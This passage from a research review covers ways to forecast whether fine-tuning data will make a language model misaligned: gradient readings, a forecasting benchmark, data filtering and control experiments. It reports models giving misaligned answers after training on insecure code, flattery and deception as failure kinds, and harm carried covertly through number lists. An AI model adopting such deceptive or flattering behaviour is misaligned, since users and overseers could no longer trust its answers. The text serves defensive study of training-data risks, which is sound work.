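#### Forecasting the rest of the run

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each data set and measured the margins at six checkpoints. Across questions, the first-step reading correlated with the later change in the margin at 0.77 to 0.80. The fitted slope was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375, so most of the predictable change had occurred by step 20.

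Most of this forecast was not specific to insecure code, because some margins move easily whatever the model trains on. Suppose three questions have margin gradients that point the same way, with lengths of 1, 2 and 4. Any update along that direction moves the third margin four times as far as the first, whether the training text is insecure code or recipes. The reading then correlates perfectly with the change across the three questions but doesn't show which text is dangerous. In Nadaf's runs, the educational version also raised the average margin.

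A stricter test would check, for each question, whether the difference between the two versions' first-step readings predicts the difference between their later margins. Taking differences would cancel everything the two versions share, leaving only the effect of the framing.

The first-step difference did not predict the model's answers after training. A judge model checked 400 responses per run and found no misaligned answers from the original model, 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. If anything, the educational data, which was supposed to be safer, did more harm. The gradient difference was real, but too small or too indirectly related to behaviour to show which data set was worse. All of these results come from one model with low rates of misalignment.

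Nadaf also tried to prevent misalignment by removing a small set of directions associated with a reckless speaker. Removing them from the model's activations throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%).

### Forecasts from reading the data

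Predicting harm before training does not require gradients. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set will clearly increase one kind of failure, as measured by multiple-choice tests. The final test used stronger models and data sets that were not used to build the forecaster.

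Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65. The best system reached 0.801. It uses a language model to search the data set for harmful patterns and rate how consistently and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these two ratings with how often that misbehaviour usually occurs and how often the model being trained showed it before training.

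The 0.801 and Mistral's 0.865 measure different abilities. Chen and colleagues predicted whether a whole data set would cause a failure, without training on it, while Reddy and colleagues ranked individual examples using a model that had already gone wrong. Nobody has run both methods on the same data sets before training. The forecaster has the practical advantage of working for models whose weights are private, but it is weak on data that shows no sign of the problem. One example is the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, where the harm depends on which model wrote the data and which one learns from it.

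Using the forecasts to filter data has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a standard training set, and had a language model remove suspicious ones, guided by the forecast. On the multiple-choice tests, filtering this way added the least misalignment for all four models, with one tie, but it did not consistently do better than deleting the same number of conversations at random. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

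### Choosing probes and controls

A score can detect only the kinds of harm that its probes cover. GradShield's probe covers the choice between refusing and complying, so there is no reason to expect it to find examples that teach flattery or bad medical advice. SafeTulu's 43,469 unsafe answers cover a wider range of harms, but Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety. Using a separate probe set for each harm is better than averaging them together, because opposite effects can cancel in an average. Some probes should be kept out of the scoring to test whether the filter works on cases that weren't used to build it.

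The probes' answers matter as much as their questions. Screening for misalignment with harmful answers written by another model can reverse the ranking, as the failed transfer to Qwen shows. Scoring the difference between each harmful answer and a safe answer to the same question helps to separate behaviour from topic. It does not remove the problem, because Nadaf's margin was such a difference and harmless chat still raised it.

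A few comparisons would expose most of the errors described here before anyone relies on a filter:

- Score some harmless data of the same format and length as the suspect data. If it scores as high, the filter is responding to something other than harm.
- Where possible, score pairs that differ only in the feature of interest, such as the same code with two framings.
- Check whether length or gradient size alone would give nearly the same ranking.
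- Remove the same number of examples at random, and in a separate run remove those that a language model judge marks as worst. Keep the mix of subsets the same in the random removal, or the filter may get credit for simply dropping one kind of data.
- Train on each version several times and measure the behaviour itself, in open-ended answers as well as by loss or multiple choice.

The training runs take the most compute, but they can be small. The five-group test needs only 1,000 examples per group, and it checks the whole ranking, while a single filtered data set checks only one cut-off. The test should include a random group of the same size to show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning does.
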